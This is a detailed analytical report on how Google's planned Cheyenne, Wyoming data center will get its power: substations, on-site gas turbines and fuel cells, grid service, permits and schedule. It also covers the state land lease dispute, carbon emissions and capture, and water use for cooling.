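A substation joins power lines, and most also change the voltage. High voltage suits long distances because it delivers the same power with less current, which wastes less energy as heat. Moving 600 MW takes about 1,500 amperes at 230 kilovolts (kV) and about 10,000 amperes at 34.5 kV.

Black Hills' new Robinson Substation only joins 230 kV lines, and its circuit breakers can disconnect a faulty line while the others keep working. It has room for ten lines, with six places reserved for later. Two half-mile lines will run to a substation that Tallgrass is building, so the other two places presumably connect to Cheyenne Light's existing system. That system is close by, since a photograph with Jean's article shows transmission lines following Highway 85 through the site.

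The turbines and fuel cells feed Tallgrass's substation at 230 kV. The substation lowers the voltage to 34.5 kV, and about twenty lines carry the power another mile and a half to the data center. At a load of 1.8 GW, each line would carry about 90 MW. Most of this power never enters the grid that serves Cheyenne.

The plants can send at most 600 MW through Robinson to the wider grid, according to Tallgrass's July filing with FERC. Black Hills will provide almost the same amount of grid service, 590 MW, in the other direction. The same equipment or grid study probably determined both figures.

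### Permits for the power plants

Black Hills' own gas plants seem to have the most paperwork left. In October, Pattanaik reported the plan to build them, but coverage of the deal does not mention an application for a CPCN, the certificate a Wyoming utility needs before it builds a major facility. The commission took about four months to approve the $20.5 million substation. The gas plants will cost almost 90 times as much, and their approval will probably take longer. If Black Hills applied in early 2027 and the commission took six to twelve months, construction would start between mid-2027 and early 2028, too late for the plants to supply the first power. Tallgrass and AEP probably don't need this certificate because they will sell to Black Hills and not to the public.

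Tallgrass already has an air permit for 42 turbines. Two are the large Mitsubishi machines that will power the campus long term, 16 are smaller permanent units, and 24 are temporary. On 21 July it asked the state to let it install 56 turbines instead, with less total capacity and a different mix of manufacturers. Both versions include the same two large turbines, so a slow decision should not delay those, but it could delay the smaller machines, which are supposed to supply the data center first.

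In the permit modeling, short-term nitrogen dioxide levels near the site reach 99.7% of the legal limit, so the state has little room to approve changes that would raise them. A smaller fleet should be easier to approve, but different machines in different places can still raise the level at a particular point on the fence line.

Wyoming's Industrial Siting Council reviews very expensive industrial projects for their effects on housing, roads and public services. The power hub costs enough to need that review unless an exemption covers it. It is unclear whether the council has made a decision.

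Tallgrass also asked FERC for a waiver covering its substation and the short lines that feed it. Owners of transmission lines normally have to let other companies use them on published terms, but that requirement has little purpose when a thousand feet of wire connects a turbine to its only customer. FERC has granted many such waivers, so a refusal would be surprising. Tallgrass wanted the order by 1 September so that it could start raising money that month. Mitsubishi's turbine announcement put the total investment at more than $7 billion, well above the figure implied by the turbine prices assumed earlier, and lenders are unlikely to commit that much before the permits are in order.

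The county acted the quickest, approving the zone change in about three months without conditions. The commissioners approved both site plans unanimously. Google's smaller campus needs its own county approval, but the commissioners will probably approve its four buildings because they already accepted five. The data center's builder will also need a new stormwater permit to replace the one that ended in June.

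### Gas and turbines

The gas will come from Tallgrass's Rockies Express Pipeline, a 1,700-mile line that crosses the southeastern corner of Wyoming. Tallgrass is building a 7.2-mile, 36-inch-wide branch from it to the power hub for $57.3 million. In July, workers were laying out pipe and boring under obstacles, and had nearly finished the concrete at the meter station.

The branch can carry 419,000 dekatherms a day, and a dekatherm is one million British thermal units (Btu). At the 8,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, that is enough to generate about 2.2 GW around the clock, a fifth more than the data center's load. The small turbines are less efficient. If they generated all the power and needed 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the branch could support only 1.84 GW. That is enough for a 1.8 GW campus but not for the 10 GW that the first developers talked about. Somebody also has to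 buy the gas and reserve space on the main pipeline, and the branch's capacity does not guarantee that either will be available in cold winter weather.

The two large turbines are combined-cycle units, which use their exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. They burn less gas per kilowatt-hour than simple-cycle turbines but take much longer to build. In its most recent studies, Tallgrass expects the power hub's construction workforce to peak at 2,740 people in early 2028. A plant with that many builders on site is usually months from completion, so the large turbines will probably not be running when Black Hills plans to start service.

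The temporary turbines are meant to fill this gap. They are derived from jet engines, and some arrive on trailers. Tallgrass plans to use them to power the first data center loads and then as backup while the permanent plant starts up.

### What the Ready Wyoming line adds

In December 2025, Black Hills finished Ready Wyoming, a $350 million, 260-mile transmission project that connects its electric systems in Wyoming and South Dakota (Black Hills Corp., 2026). Before that, the company depended more on other companies' lines to move power between the two systems. Now it can bring electricity to Cheyenne from its South Dakota plants and from more sellers.

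The line makes Google's grid service more dependable but does not replace the on-site plants. A single 230 kV line typically carries a few hundred megawatts, and Cheyenne's other customers need part of that. The line also adds no generating capacity, so it helps only when a supplier at the other end has spare power.

On 6 May 2026 Cheyenne Light also joined the Western Energy Imbalance Market, in which utilities in 12 states trade power shortly before they need it. *Black Hills Corp.’s South Dakota and Wyoming electric utility subsidiaries*, a release from CAISO, the California grid operator that runs the market, describes it as a way to find the cheapest available power and manage congested lines. The market suits a data center whose load changes from minute to minute. It can't replace firm capacity, because every member wants to buy during a regional shortage.

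About $300 million of Ready Wyoming's cost goes onto customers' bills through a special transmission charge. This probably explains much of the household charge that Cheyenne Light applied for in November 2025. If so, customers are already paying for a line that will help serve Google, so how much of the cost Google covers will matter to them.

In June 2026 the utility proposed a new rule for sharing such costs, and Google petitioned to join the case in August. Large customers would pay the full cost of new transmission built for them, plus a share of the common network's cost based on their load. They would have to commit to ten-year demand forecasts that they could raise but not lower, provide collateral, and pay a fee if they left. Cheyenne Light wanted the rule to take effect on 1 January 2027. If the commission approved it in that form, it would remove much of the risk that Google could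 leave and raise everyone else's share of the network's cost, though how much would depend on the size of the exit fee.

The 590 MW of grid service may need more transmission than the companies have announced. Howland reports new Microsoft deals, so other large customers will want capacity on the same lines.

### What happens if something fails

The data center could probably run without the grid if all the on-site plants were working, but it could not run fully on the grid alone. The figures below are based on the 2.1 GW of contracted resources and 590 MW of grid service, and assume that each large turbine provides 580 MW at Cheyenne's altitude.

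| What fails | Capacity left | Compared with a 1.8 GW load |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2.1 GW | Enough |
| One large turbine | 2.1 GW | Enough |
| Grid connection and one large turbine | 1.5 GW | 0.3 GW short |
| All on-site plants | 0.59 GW | 1.2 GW short |
| Tallgrass's whole substation | None | Batteries and backup only |

The data center could plausibly lose the grid and a turbine together, because a disturbance on the grid can make a generator shut down. Google would then have to switch off about a sixth of its load within seconds. This would be expensive but manageable, because AI training can pause and resume from a saved copy. If Tallgrass kept its temporary turbines after the large ones were finished, they could cover the shortfall.

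Tallgrass's substation is the weakest point in the layout. Both on-site and grid power reach the data center through it, so spare generators would not help if it failed. Engineers normally divide such a substation into sections that can work separately, and losing all of it is unlikely, but a fire or a control failure could disable a large part of it.

The campus will also have a battery bank on Google's side of the meter. Batteries can keep computers running while backup generators start, or give the computers time to shut down properly. The tariff has required on-site backup generation since 2024. Google could meet this requirement with generators that the utility builds and owns for a single customer, which Black Hills Energy (2024) lists as an option.

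### The schedule to 2031

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Decision date in AEP's fuel cell contract with Google |
| 1 January 2027 | Proposed start of the new transmission cost rule |
| 2027 | Google's demand begins to grow, according to the October announcement |
| Early 2028 | Black Hills' service begins, according to its June statement; workforce peaks at the power hub |
| December 2028 | Full service from AEP's fuel cells |
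| 2030 | Google's demand reaches its planned level |
| 2031 | Reported completion of the campus |
| 2048 | The agreements with Black Hills end |

In June Black Hills Corp. expected service to begin in early 2028, but the October terms, as Enerdata summarized them, have demand growing from 2027. Most likely both are right, because a data center needs power for months before it opens to test its cooling, electrical systems and first racks of computers. Testing could put a small load on the system in late 2027, with regular service starting a few months later. AEP expects its fuel cells to contribute to earnings in 2027, which fits this explanation. The signed contracts may instead have set an earlier start, but neither company has announced one.

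Laramie County's planning director described construction as running to 2031, a year past 2030. The extra year may cover offices, roads and the last equipment in buildings that already have power, or the director may have been describing a slower timetable than the one in the contracts.

The four data center buildings are similar, so suppose each needs a quarter of the load, or 450 MW. Each would then use slightly more power than all of Cheyenne Light's customers did at their record peak. The full 590 MW of grid service could run the first building. Adding AEP's 702 MW of fuel cells would bring the total to 1,292 MW, almost enough for three buildings, but with no reserve. A one-year delay in Tallgrass's large turbines would therefore not stop the project, provided the other sources were ready.

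The permits, land and grid connections may not be ready in time, most likely because of Black Hills' own plants, whose approval is the least advanced. Until those plants run, the grid service depends on power bought on the market. Black Hills can supply roughly 500 MW from the market, and Microsoft and Meta already use part of it. The early service date is realistic if the first building fills up gradually, but doubtful if it needs 450 MW on opening day.

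Tallgrass's combined-cycle plant is the next most likely source of delay, because it is the largest and most complicated thing on the site. A shortage of workers could slow it down. The power hub is expected to need 2,740 workers at its peak and the data center 2,500. If the peaks coincide, the site will need more than 5,000 people in a county of about 100,000. Microsoft, Meta and Related Digital will also be hiring electricians in Cheyenne during the same years.

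AEP has the strongest reason to finish on time because the fuel cells must be ready by the end of 2028 to qualify for a federal tax credit. Missing that date would cost up to $1.2 billion, assuming a 30% credit on the whole $4 billion. Google can send the fuel cells to another site if the Cheyenne project doesn't go ahead. AEP's public commitment in October makes that unlikely, but the contract still included the December decision date in the summer.

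The substation, the pipeline branch and the county approvals are unlikely to cause much delay.

### The dispute over state land

Google and Tallgrass also want exclusive use of about 1,700 acres of state land in Laramie County, potentially for 70 years. Bleizeffer (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Wyoming state land would be closed to public*, that the proposal went to Wyoming's top elected officials as a "public closure". The officials were due to consider it on 3 December but postponed their decision that day (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Wyoming delays decision on Google, Tallgrass data center lease*).

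The companies say they need exclusive access. They may want a security zone around the plants or room to expand. The 1,700 acres exceed the 1,375-acre industrial park, and the county has already approved a data center and a power hub that fit inside the park. Tallgrass has also been buying private land outside the park, including a full square mile in July. This suggests that the companies are planning for more than the four buildings. If so, a refusal would limit later growth but probably not delay the first power.

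A 70-year lease signed in 2026 could run to 2096, 48 years after the power agreements end in 2048. The state could reduce this gap by tying the lease to the data center's operation, or by closing only the parts of the land where the companies build.

The objection is that the public would lose land it can now use. Wyoming generally allows hunting, fishing and other recreation on state land that people can reach legally, and most land around Cheyenne is private. Closing 1,700 acres, about 2.7 square miles, would remove little of the state land open to recreation across Wyoming, but possibly a good deal of what is within a short drive of Cheyenne, the state's largest city.

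Wyoming holds state land in trust, mainly to earn money for schools. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2022) explained in a memo on leasing that farm and grazing leases must bring the "greatest benefit to the state trust land beneficiaries". That rule covers agriculture, but the same duty to earn money makes it hard to turn down a tenant who will pay far more than a rancher. Given that duty, the strongest argument against the lease would be that the rent is too low for 70 years of exclusive use.

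A recent Wyoming Supreme Court ruling helps the companies a little, because it shows that an energy lease on state trust land can survive a challenge. The Powell Tribune's *Energy project lease on state trust land moves forward* (2026) reported in early November that the court had restored a lease for the Pronghorn H2 wind project after a lower court threw it out. The case also shows that opponents can tie up a lease in court after the state has approved it.

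### Local support and opposition

Cheyenne's mayor welcomed the campus in 2025, and no Laramie County commissioner voted against it. Supporters cite jobs and funding. Walter promised thousands of jobs in Google's November announcement, and *Google pushes ahead with plans for $17 billion Wyoming data center* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported pledges of millions in local taxes and grants for science and technology education. Many of the jobs will be in construction and end by about 2031, while the tax payments should last as long as the campus does.

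Opponents have worried about power, water and emissions from the start. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Wyoming County Approves What Could Become the Largest Data Center in US* included a summary that covered both the gains for Wyoming's energy industry and the strain on water supplies. Critics also urged the commissioners to reconsider the project, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts* (2026). That article overstates the campus's power use, putting it at nearly three times that of the whole state. Wyoming uses roughly 17 TWh of electricity a year, so a campus using 13.4 TWh would add about 80%.

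In June 2026 Governor Mark Gordon issued an order telling developers to build data centers "the Wyoming way". *Gov. Gordon demands data center developers 'do it the Wyoming way'* (Bleizeffer, 2026) linked the order to anxiety that the projects together could triple the state's electricity consumption. The order did not satisfy everyone, and an August column, *Sorry, governor. Opposing data centers doesn’t make us sheep* (Madrid, 2026), compared the boom to earlier industries that had promised Wyoming "the moon". Meta is fighting a fine over water pollution from its Cheyenne data center, the news site Heatmap reported. That dispute has not helped the industry's standing in the city, and although Google had no part in it, residents may judge Google's promises by it.

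Public land is a separate concern, and people who have nothing against data centers may share it. Before the November elections, *Wyoming chooses public lands at the ballot box* (Peterson, 2026) reported that observers thought voters had come to see the threat to public lands as critical. Developers elsewhere are looking at federal land too, and the federal Bureau of Land Management controls about 18 million acres in Wyoming, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026). Closing 1,700 acres for Google could therefore set a precedent.

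After the November elections went badly for data centers nationally, utility executives talked less about data center customers and more about affordable power and good relations with incoming officials (Lutz, 2026, *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*).

Wyoming Governor Gordon leaves office in January. If the decision on the land lease comes after that, his successor will take part in it. The new governor will also appoint members of the Public Service Commission as their terms end. Newly elected officials will therefore have some influence over the lease and the approval of Black Hills' gas plants, but little over the substation or the site plans, which already have their permits.

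## Carbon emissions, carbon capture and water

Google's three named suppliers all use natural gas, so the campus will cause carbon dioxide emissions whenever its computers are running. Google has promised to capture and store most of the carbon dioxide from one, AEP's fuel cell plant.

### How much carbon dioxide the plants could emit

An estimate needs only two numbers:

annual emissions = annual energy × emissions per megawatt-hour

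At a constant 1.8 GW, the campus would use 15.8 TWh a year, or 15.8 million megawatt-hours. Burning natural gas emits about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu. At the 8,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, that is 0.42 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or roughly 0.4. Without capture, the plants would emit about 6.3 million tonnes a year, about the same as 1.4 million typical American cars.

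This figure is illustrative. The table varies the average load and the efficiency of the plants, with emissions in millions of tonnes a year.

| Average load | Efficient combined-cycle plants (0.35 t/MWh) | Mixed plants (0.40 t/MWh) | Small turbines (0.50 t/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 85% | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The right-hand column matters most in the first years, when small temporary turbines will supply much of the power. By the time the campus is full, Tallgrass's large combined-cycle turbines should be running, so the middle column will be the better guide.

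The state air permit for Tallgrass's site lists higher potential greenhouse gas emissions, at 10.4 million US tons (9.4 million tonnes) a year, according to measuredai. This is the maximum if the equipment runs as much as the permit allows. Actual emissions should be well below it, because the permitted turbines can produce 2.2 GW at Cheyenne's altitude, more than the data center needs. Tallgrass's pending amendment would cut the turbines' capacity to 1.83 GW and would probably lower the maximum. The maximum presumably excludes emissions from any plant that Black Hills builds elsewhere.

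### Air pollution and gas leaks

Turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, which form when a flame is hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to react. These gases irritate the lungs and help to form smog. In the permit modeling, fine particles reach 96% of their annual limit, and nitrogen dioxide comes slightly closer to its short-term limit. Such models usually assume that equipment runs at its highest allowed emission rate in weather that disperses pollution poorly, so the air will normally be cleaner than the modeling shows. The permit requires air monitors near the site within 180 days of startup, for at least three years.

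The fuel cells have no flame and produce very little nitrogen oxide, so they are the cleanest part of the supply for people living nearby, even without carbon capture. A neighboring community's homeowners' association listed turbine emissions and odors among its concerns in a letter to the county, according to Inside Climate News' *Wyoming County Approves Construction of What Could Become the Largest Data Center*.

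Johanna Fornberg, a researcher at Greenpeace USA, also pointed out in that article that gas leaks before it reaches a power plant. Natural gas is mostly methane, and a tonne of methane warms the climate about 30 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. Burning about 2.3 million tonnes of methane emits 6.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If another 1% of that amount of methane leaked from wells and pipelines each year, it would have the same effect as 0.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane warms the climate about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so the same leak would equal 1.8 million tonnes.

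Leak rates vary a lot between gas fields, and the rate for Google's supply is unclear. Capture equipment at the power plant does not reduce these leaks.

### Why fuel cells are easier to capture from

The cost of carbon capture depends heavily on how much other gas is mixed with the carbon dioxide. A gas turbine takes in far more air than it needs to burn its fuel, and most of that air comes out of the exhaust unchanged. Carbon dioxide makes up about 4% of the exhaust, so a capture plant has to treat about 25 cubic meters of exhaust for every cubic meter of carbon dioxide in it.

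The usual carbon capture method uses amines, chemicals that bind carbon dioxide when cool and release it when heated. The exhaust first passes through a boiler that recovers its heat as steam. The cooled gas then enters a tall tower, where an amine solution absorbs most of the carbon dioxide. In a second vessel, steam heats the solution until it releases the carbon dioxide, and the solution returns to the tower. Compressors then pressurize the carbon dioxide for transport. The steam and the compressors use energy that would otherwise generate electricity, typically a tenth or more of a plant's output. For Tallgrass's two large turbines, a tenth would be about 115 MW.

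The fuel-side exhaust of a fuel cell contains hardly any nitrogen. Each molecule of methane ends up as one molecule of carbon dioxide and two of water:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

If a fuel cell used all its fuel, the exhaust from its fuel side would be one third carbon dioxide and two thirds steam. The carbon dioxide would be about eight times as concentrated as in turbine exhaust, and cooling would condense the steam into water that drains away. In practice, some hydrogen and carbon monoxide pass through unused, and the operator has to burn them with oxygen or send them back to the cells. The equipment must also keep out the air-side exhaust, which would dilute the carbon dioxide. Once the water and unused fuel are removed, the remaining gas is nearly pure carbon dioxide, so the plant doesn't need an amine tower to separate it.

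Neither method has a long record at this size on gas-fired power. Google is backing a 400 MW gas plant in Illinois that is designed to capture about 90% of its emissions, according to the Associated Press' *Google touts fossil fuel-powered data center with almost no emissions* (2025). The plant will use an amine system and a Mitsubishi M501JAC turbine, and Tallgrass has ordered two turbines of the same model. Power Magazine reported that the Illinois plant's developer was aiming to start operations in 2030, and that the developer's documents mention capturing only "some percentage" of the carbon dioxide. Tallgrass will therefore probably have to choose its design before it can learn from the Illinois plant's operation.

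### What the companies have committed to

The project included carbon storage from the start. Under the 2025 plan, Tallgrass would capture and store the carbon dioxide, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Cheyenne to get massive AI data center powered by gas* (2025). Utility Dive describes Tallgrass's nearby storage hub as a major factor in the choice of site. The wording was weaker by January 2026, when Crusoe's chief real estate officer, Matt Field, told the county commissioners that the first phase would use gas, with a potential pathway to storage later.

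Google's November announcement made part of the carbon capture plan firm again. Ehsan reports that Tallgrass's hub will store most of the fuel cell plant's emissions, but that capture on Tallgrass's turbines is still in engineering study.

| Plants | Owner | Status of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 702 MW of fuel cells | AEP | Planned for most of the emissions |
| Gas turbines at the power hub | Tallgrass | Engineering study |
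| New gas plants | Black Hills | No known plan |

Headlines can make Google's carbon capture commitment sound broader than it is. *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming* (Bleizeffer, 2026) says in its summary line that Google promises to capture carbon dioxide emissions, without specifying which ones. Udinmwen writes that Google is pushing carbon capture to 1 GW, which is probably the sum of the Cheyenne fuel cells and the Illinois plant, since 702 MW and 400 MW add up to 1.1 GW.

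At 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the fuel cells would produce about 2.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they ran continuously. If capturing "most" of this means 90%, the project would store 1.9 million tonnes a year and cut the campus's total from 6.3 million to 4.4 million, though "most" could mean less. The one firm capture plan would therefore cover a little under a third of the campus's emissions. If 3% of the gas supply leaked, the leaks would cause slightly more warming over a century than this capture would prevent.

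Adding 90% capture to all the other plants would cut the total to about 0.6 million tonnes, not counting emissions from the extra gas needed to run the capture equipment. The engineering study therefore matters more for the climate than the fuel cell project does.

It is unclear when capture at the fuel cells would begin. A database of carbon storage projects lists the capture plan, under the name *Project Tembo*, as "in development". According to the entry, the project would use Bloom's technology, and Tallgrass would handle transport and storage. The fuel cells can make electricity without capture equipment, and AEP has to finish them by the end of 2028 to get its tax credit, so they could well run for some time before any carbon dioxide is stored underground.

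#### Black Hills' plants

Black Hills has planned a gas plant in a rural area north of Cheyenne, across the city from Google's campus. Residents opposed it at a meeting in June, according to *Not In Our Backyard* (Jean, 2026). One argued that the only reason to build there was "to put a data center there". This is a suspicion, and it isn't clear whether the plant is meant for Google.

If Black Hills' new plants supplied the full 590 MW of grid service all year, they would emit about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as the fuel cells would before capture. They will probably run less than that if the microgrid supplies most of the power. Capture equipment is harder to pay for at a plant that is often idle, because the owner spends the same on equipment but stores less carbon dioxide.

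### Where the carbon dioxide would go

Tallgrass's Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub, in the same county as the campus, collects carbon dioxide by pipeline, compresses it and injects it into deep rock. EPA's *Technical Review of Subpart RR MRV Plan for Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub* (2025) describes six injection sites with one well each, designed to hold 116.8 million tonnes in total.

The wells lead to the Lyons formation, porous sandstone about 60 feet thick and 9,000 feet down. At that depth the pressure turns carbon dioxide into a dense fluid, which fills the tiny spaces between the sand grains. The fluid is lighter than the salty water already there and tends to rise, so the site needs a good seal. Two formations of shale, siltstone and similar rock, each about 250 feet thick, lie above the sandstone. Tallgrass found no faults crossing the area that the carbon dioxide is expected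 to reach.

Tallgrass must watch for leaks by measuring well pressure and testing air, soil gas and groundwater. Monitoring continues for at least 50 years after injection stops, so if the hub closed when Google's power agreements end in 2048, monitoring would last until at least 2098. The agency accepted Tallgrass's judgment that leaks are unlikely, but it reviewed only the monitoring plan and said its review does not endorse the project.

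#### Permits and start date

Storage wells need a Class VI permit, which Wyoming issues itself. The state sent Tallgrass the final permit for the first well, Juniper, on 27 June 2025 (Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Underground Injection Control Class VI Permit 2022-235v1.1-Juniper I-1* (2025)). By that October, Juniper had permission to inject, while the other five wells had permission only for construction. The entry for *Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub (WY) (Juniper I-1)* in a public list of storage facilities gives the site's status as operational and its first year as 2025.

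The federal government owns some of the underground space and has approved the use of 480 acres of it, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM approves southeast Wyoming carbon sequestration project*. The whole hub covers nearly 200,000 acres.

#### Whether the hub has room

The hub was built for other customers. Its main supply line is Trailblazer, a former natural gas pipeline. Tallgrass planned to convert 392 miles of it. The Bureau of Land Management's *Tallgrass Southeast Wyoming CO2 Sequestration Project Environmental Assessment* (2025) puts the pipeline's capacity at more than 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

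Estimates of the wells' capacity differ. In the comments below its article, measuredai put the wells' design rate at 5.1 million tonnes a year. The same database that lists the capture project gives 9 million tonnes a year and 132 million in total for the *Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub*. The 9 million is close to what Trailblazer can carry, so it may describe the pipeline better than the wells. EPA's lower figure for total capacity is safer because it comes from the monitoring plan that Tallgrass submitted.

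The hub has room for the fuel cells' CO2, which at 1.9 million tonnes a year would total 39 million tonnes over 20 years, a third of EPA's total of 116.8 million. Capturing 90% from every plant that serves the campus would produce 5.7 million tonnes a year, which is more than the lower design rate. Over 20 years that would fill 114 million tonnes of the space and leave almost no room for the Nebraska plants that already use the hub. Full capture in Cheyenne would therefore need more wells, more storage rock or both.

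The carbon dioxide also has to travel from the campus to the hub, whose mailing address is in Carpenter, roughly 20 miles to the east. measuredai had seen no filing for a pipeline between them. A rancher who lives across from the compressor station replied that, according to contractors and employees, the plan had always included carbon dioxide from the data center's power plants. Google's announcement supports this account. The rancher also complained that the station had escaped all oversight, but that seems too strong because measuredai had counted six state air-permit actions for the hub since June 2024.

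#### The tax credit

The federal government pays for much of carbon capture and storage through the Section 45Q tax credit. The credit is worth $85 for each tonne of carbon dioxide stored permanently underground, for 12 years after the capture equipment starts working. The operator of the storage site needs an approved monitoring plan before anyone can claim the credit, and Tallgrass received that approval in October 2025 (EPA's *Monitoring, Reporting and Verification (MRV) Plan for Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub* (2025)).

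For 1.9 million tonnes a year, the credit would come to about $160 million annually and $1.9 billion over 12 years. The 12-year total is nearly half the cost of the fuel cell plant, but it has to cover the capture equipment, the pipeline and the storage. The credit pays the same for a tonne from a turbine, which costs more to capture. This may explain why the companies have committed to capturing carbon from the fuel cells but are still studying capture from the turbines. If capture began in 2028, the credit would run out around 2040, and somebody would have to pay for capture without it for the last eight years of the power contracts.

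### Google's climate goals

Google's two main climate goals for 2030 are to halve its emissions from their 2019 level and to run on carbon-free energy every hour of the day on every grid where it operates. In its 2025 environmental report, Google put its 2024 emissions at 11.5 million tonnes, 51% above 2019. That implies a 2019 level of about 7.6 million tonnes and a 2030 goal of about 3.8 million.

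At full load and without carbon capture, the Cheyenne plants would emit 6.3 million tonnes, more than the 2030 goal for the entire company. Capture at the fuel cells would reduce this to 4.4 million. At an average load of 85%, that figure would fall to about 3.5 million, nearly equal to the goal.

Google's reported emissions may rise by less than this. It will own none of the power plants, so it will count their emissions as coming from purchased electricity. The accounting method behind its goal lets a company lower that number by buying clean energy elsewhere. The hourly goal is harder to meet this way because it applies to each grid separately, so wind power bought in Texas does not make gas-fired electricity in Cheyenne count as carbon-free.

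Google presents gas with carbon capture as an addition to its clean energy purchases that can help with the climate impact of its growing data centers, according to ESG Today's *Google Adds Gas + Carbon Capture to Data Center Clean Energy Portfolio*. The argument for such plants is that they run regardless of the weather. Early buyers can also make a technology cheaper for everyone else. KR Sridhar, the chief executive of Bloom Energy, which sells the fuel cells, told Axios' *AI surge gives carbon capture a new push* (2026) that big tech companies "will be the leaders in demonstrating carbon capture". His prediction has some support, as Axios counted at least five American projects under consideration that would capture carbon dioxide from gas plants tied to data centers.

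Fornberg rejects carbon capture altogether. She told Inside Climate News that it is expensive, uses a lot of energy, "often just increases net emissions" and extends the life of fossil fuel plants. The emissions claim is doubtful for the fuel cells alone, because their exhaust needs little treatment and the carbon dioxide is stored permanently. Her comparison with clean energy is a stronger argument. Google is adding 1.6 GW of wind and solar power for its Minnesota data center, and Wyoming is one of the windiest states in the country.

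Wind alone could not replace the gas plants. At an average output of 40% of capacity, it would take about 4.5 GW of wind turbines to produce 15.8 TWh a year, and the campus would still need another source on calm days. A mix of wind and gas is more realistic. If wind supplied 30% of the energy and the gas plants ran less, emissions would fall by about 1.9 million tonnes a year, as much as the planned capture would save, and less gas would leak from the supply system. The 2025 plan for the campus included renewable energy, but the sources Google has named for Cheyenne do not.

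### Air cooling and water

Almost all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. Many data centers remove this heat by evaporating water. Telecompaper reports that Google's Cheyenne campus will be air-cooled instead, to limit the strain on local water. In a typical air-cooled system, a sealed loop of liquid carries heat from the computers to large outdoor radiators, and fans blow air across them. On hot days, chillers, which work like refrigerators, can cool the liquid further.

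The water this saves can be estimated from the heat that evaporation removes. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters. If the campus used 13.4 TWh a year and removed all the heat by evaporation, it would need 20 billion liters, or 5.3 billion gallons. A real evaporative system in Cheyenne would use less, because outside air is cold enough to provide the cooling for much of the year, but it could still need billions of gallons.

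The water permits suggest that Google will do what it has said. The campus will use groundwater and no city water. According to measuredai, seven filings with the state allow a combined 620 to 645 million gallons a year, nearly all of it from two wells. The right to use one well, for construction, expires at the end of 2030. The right to use the other is permanent, lists cooling among its uses and has a limit of 315 million gallons, about 6% of what full evaporative cooling would take.

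Google promises in its plan that cooling will use no more water after the first fill. At the January hearing, when Crusoe was still in charge, the developer said each data center would need about as much water as 20 households use in a year to fill its system, and less than three households' worth annually after that. If a household uses 110,000 gallons a year, Google's four buildings would use at most 1.3 million gallons a year after the first fill. That is less than half a percent of the permanent well's limit, so it is unclear why the campus needs such a large permit. The applicants may have wanted a wide margin, or the well may also serve other purposes.

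Jonathan Brant, an environmental engineer at the University of Wyoming, warned that even closed-loop cooling systems lose water. He was describing systems that evaporate some of their water to remove heat. His warning applies much less to sealed loops with dry radiators, unless Google adds water sprays for hot afternoons.

#### The extra electricity

Cooling with fans and chillers takes more power than evaporative cooling. Cheyenne's cool climate limits the extra power needed, although its thin air carries less heat, so the fans have to move more of it. Assuming air cooling added 5% to the campus's consumption, it would use an extra 0.67 TWh a year, more than a quarter of what Cheyenne Light's other customers use by the earlier estimate. At 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, that would emit about 270,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is a reasonable tradeoff for saving billions of gallons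 of water in a dry place.

#### Water for the power plants

The fuel cells need no water in normal operation, because they can reuse the steam they produce. The two large turbines could need a lot of water, because a combined-cycle plant has to cool its steam back into water. Mitsubishi Power expects the pair to provide about 1,150 MW. If they ran all year and used evaporative cooling, at roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, they would need about 2 billion gallons, more than three times the total the campus's permits allow. Unless Tallgrass has another water source, it will have to cool the turbines mainly with air as well.

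Some smaller turbines inject water into the flame to reduce nitrogen oxides. Capturing carbon dioxide from the large turbines with an amine system would require more cooling, which could increase either water use or the power needed for fans.

#### The wells

Neighbors worry more about the drilling than about the total amount of water used. The permanent well will go into the Lance or Fox Hills formation, below the Ogallala Aquifer, which supplies local drinking water. Randy Fox, head of the neighboring homeowners' association, asked whether the state knows the geology well enough to drill through one without harming the other. The permit reduces the risk by forbidding a well that draws from several formations at once, which could let water move between them. Water could still move through a badly sealed well or an unmapped natural connection.

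The first annual reports on how much water the production wells have pumped are due on 15 February 2027. They will mostly cover construction, so the cooling promise cannot be properly checked until after the data center opens.
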